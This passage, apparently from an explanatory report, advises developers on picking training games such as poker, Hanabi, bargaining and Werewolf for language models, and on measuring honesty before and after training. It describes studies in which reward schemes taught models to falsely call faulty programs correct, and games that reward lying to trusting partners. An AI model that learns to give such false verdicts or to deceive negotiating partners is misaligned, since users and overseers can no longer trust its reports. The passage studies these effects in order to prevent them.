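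Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on logic puzzles, Python programs and school mathematics. No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed, which they define as giving the honest verdict at most 20% of the time. Some runs with ratios slightly below 1 also recovered, because a checker rewards only successful attempts and so raises p during training. To recover, p has to rise far enough before the model stops attempting, which is the race in the paper's title. To check this explanation, they replaced the checker with a lottery that gave the same average reward at the start. All nine lottery runs with ratios below 1 collapsed, while five of the nine matching runs with a checker survived.

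The full condition for a training step to increase honesty is

p̃r/b > 1 + κ

Here p̃ is the success rate on problems where the model still gives both answers. κ is the pull toward answering "correct" that comes from correct programs, since rewarding that answer on them also makes the model give it more often for faulty ones. The pull fades as the model settles on its answers for the correct programs, so a run slightly above 1 can become less honest before it recovers.

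A larger reward for honesty does not always help. At a ratio of 3, two models ended up calling about half of all correct programs buggy, while at a ratio of 2 they did about as well on correct programs as before training. The researchers suggest starting with a large reward for confirmed faults and reducing it once p has risen.

Ignorance alone does not explain the false answers. In one set of logic puzzles, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity before training, and it could still separate true cases from false ones after the model's answers had collapsed. Bottman and Oblomkov call the false answer a bluff, but a user who asks whether a program works has good reason to rely on the reply, so the false answer is closer to lying to a partner than to betting on a bad hand in poker.

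In the mathematics test, the model earned 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −w for a wrong answer. "I don't know" is now the safe choice, and a model that answers correctly with probability p scores higher on average by choosing it when w exceeds p/(1 − p). For p = 0.7 the limit is about 2.3, and a larger penalty teaches the model to say "I don't know" to problems it could usually solve.

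These models had at most 3.8 billion parameters, and many of the results near the threshold come from a single run. The researchers also chose to reward unchecked answers, even where a full check was possible. The experiments show how a reward for reasoning can teach dishonesty, but not how often companies' rewards fall below the threshold.

### A procedure for choosing

No published experiment has tested a complete procedure for choosing training games, so this one is a recommendation based on separate results. The developer first identifies what the model is for, because a mathematics tutor, a purchasing agent and a programming agent that works with copies of itself need different social skills. A developer who can't name the skill a game should teach has little reason to include that game.

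For each remaining game, the developer should test whether a false message can raise the sender's score. The untrained model can play several hundred games under instructions to tell the truth and several hundred more under instructions to deceive when that helps it win. O'Neill and colleagues made a similar comparison in their war game, except that their ordinary agents were already free to lie. If deception doesn't raise the score at first, the developer should repeat the test during training, because both the sender and the listener will change.

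The developer should then ask whether the receiver has reason to trust the message. In poker, the receiver doesn't. If a game rewards false messages that the receiver does have reason to trust, the developer should look for another game that teaches the same skill without that combination. For example, poker and puzzles can teach probability, so the developer doesn't need to use Werewolf for that.

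When a game has no substitute, the developer can change its rules. In Deal or No Deal, giving each player some of the other's score reduces the gain from lying. The developer can also add a penalty for false claims about one's own values, which the game program can check. In the earlier example, a successful lie gained Ann 2 points. If Ben believes such lies half the time and she loses nothing when a lie fails, her average gain is 1 point, so any larger penalty removes the incentive. A penalty above 2 points works even if Ben believes every lie. However, penalties don't prevent misleading silence or claims that nobody can check, and the model that He and colleagues trained on Werewolf moved towards that kind of deception.

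A developer can prevent lying more thoroughly by restricting messages, so that players exchange only offers or the program reveals true facts for them, as it does in Hanabi. This doesn't prevent greed. The agents in Split No-Comm could not talk at all, and ordinary training still made them claim everything.

The developer can also change the learning rule. Advantage Alignment can teach a model to reward good treatment and punish bad treatment. It needs both players' scores only during training, so it fits self-play well. In a hidden-role game, the developer can reward the model only for how well it reads other players. If training still rewards some lying, inoculation prompting might keep the lying from spreading beyond the game, though nobody appears to have tried this on games.

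Whatever the choice, the developer should measure reasoning and honesty before and after training, and compare the result with an equally long run on mathematics or puzzles. Small honesty tests can easily miss a change that matters. Suppose a model lies in 10% of conversations before training and 15% afterwards. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, the developer needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85)/0.05² ≈ 680

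conversations at each stage. He and colleagues used 290.

The tests should also measure the model's ability to deceive separately from its tendency to do so, as the Cooperative AI Foundation recommends. They should also measure how easily others can exploit the model. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests including situations where the model appears to be unobserved. It is sensible to decide before seeing the results how large a loss of honesty would rule out a game, since a good mathematics score makes such a loss tempting to excuse.

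### A choice among four games

A developer who wants to turn a small base model into a mathematics and programming tutor could choose from Kuhn poker, Hanabi, a bargaining game such as Deal or No Deal, and Werewolf. The table shows a reasonable choice for this developer and for two others with different needs.

| Game | Tutor, large gain expected | Agent that negotiates for users | Tutor, small gain expected |
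|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | Use | Optional | Leave out |
| Hanabi | Only if it will work with other agents | Optional, for coordination | Only if it will work with other agents |
| Bargaining | Leave out | Use, with changes | Leave out |
| Werewolf | Leave out | At most, train it to detect liars | Leave out |

Kuhn poker is the easiest game to accept for the tutor. The players send no messages, both know they are opponents, and training on this game alone produced most of SPIRAL's gain. Hanabi doesn't reward lies either, but it teaches coordination, which is of little use to a tutor that works alone.

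The bargaining game fails both tests. Ann can gain by misstating her values, and Ben has some reason to believe her because both lose if they don't agree. No experiment has shown that the game improves a model's mathematics, so the tutor's developer has no reason to accept that risk. Werewolf is worse because one side has to lie to win. Puzzles can improve reasoning without hidden roles.

The developer should train one copy of the model on poker and puzzles and another on puzzles alone. If adding poker doesn't improve the model's strategic reasoning, the developer can drop it.

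### When the model will negotiate for users

A model that will buy, sell or settle disputes for users needs training in bargaining, and neither poker nor Hanabi can replace bargaining games. Without that training, other negotiators could exploit the model at its users' expense.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* recommends arranging environments in order of difficulty, because a model can't learn complex cooperation until it has mastered simpler forms. In Deal or No Deal, the developer could begin with a fully shared score so that the model learns to find good divisions. The developer could then gradually reduce the weight on the other player's score. Later games should last several rounds and reveal the players' true values after each round, so that a partner can respond to a lie. At that stage, the model needs to be trained with Advantage Alignment or a similar method, and some of its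 partners should be greedy or dishonest. Nobody has tested this whole sequence on a language model.

The developer can also encourage hard bargaining without encouraging lies. In the war game, O'Neill and colleagues raised their agents' win rate from 22.2% to 30.9% by telling them to negotiate more aggressively. This achieved most of the gain that came from telling them to deceive. Ying and colleagues found that agents could learn to win contracts while making fewer false claims, though they needed much more forceful rhetoric.

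For the honesty test, the developer could use the haggling task from Miceli-Barone and colleagues, which covers cases where neither side, one side or both sides have private information. Comparing a model's behavior across these cases would make it clear if the model is honest only when the other side already knows the facts.

To get models to cooperate, changing the conditions they interact under may work better than changing the models. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde describes an experiment in which six language models played several games, mostly social dilemmas, with different kinds of outside support. On a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means full cooperation, the models averaged 0.07 without support. Playing repeatedly with the same partner raised this to 0.59, letting a mediator choose the moves raised it to 0.70, and contracts raised it to 0.80.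 Showing players how a partner had treated others helped much less, and the two versions of this scored 0.32 and 0.23.

A contract moves points between players according to what they do. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, suppose anyone who defects on a cooperator must give the cooperator 3 points. If the other player cooperates, defecting now earns 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 for cooperating. If the other player defects, cooperating earns 0 + 3 = 3, more than the 1 for defecting. Even a selfish player now does best by cooperating. But this requires a platform that can enforce the contract, and a developer whose agent negotiates by email with strangers usually won't have one.

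Werewolf could still be a small part of the training, since a negotiator benefits from recognising lies, but only if the model is rewarded for judging other players correctly and not for fooling them. Recorded negotiations where the true facts are known would be closer to the job, so they are worth trying first.

### When the expected reasoning gain is small

The tutor's developer might instead start from a model that has already had extensive reasoning training. SPIRAL improved such a model by 1.4 points, which may be about the most a developer can expect from Kuhn poker. A gain this small is hard to distinguish from chance, and verifying it could easily take more work than it justifies. The developer would do better to use the computing time for training on mathematics, code and puzzles, after checking that the rewards don't favor an unchecked answer over an honest attempt.

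A small expected gain hardly changes the decision for a developer training a negotiating agent. The developer chose the bargaining game to teach bargaining, so they should judge it by the deals the agent reaches and by whether the agent tells the truth while negotiating.
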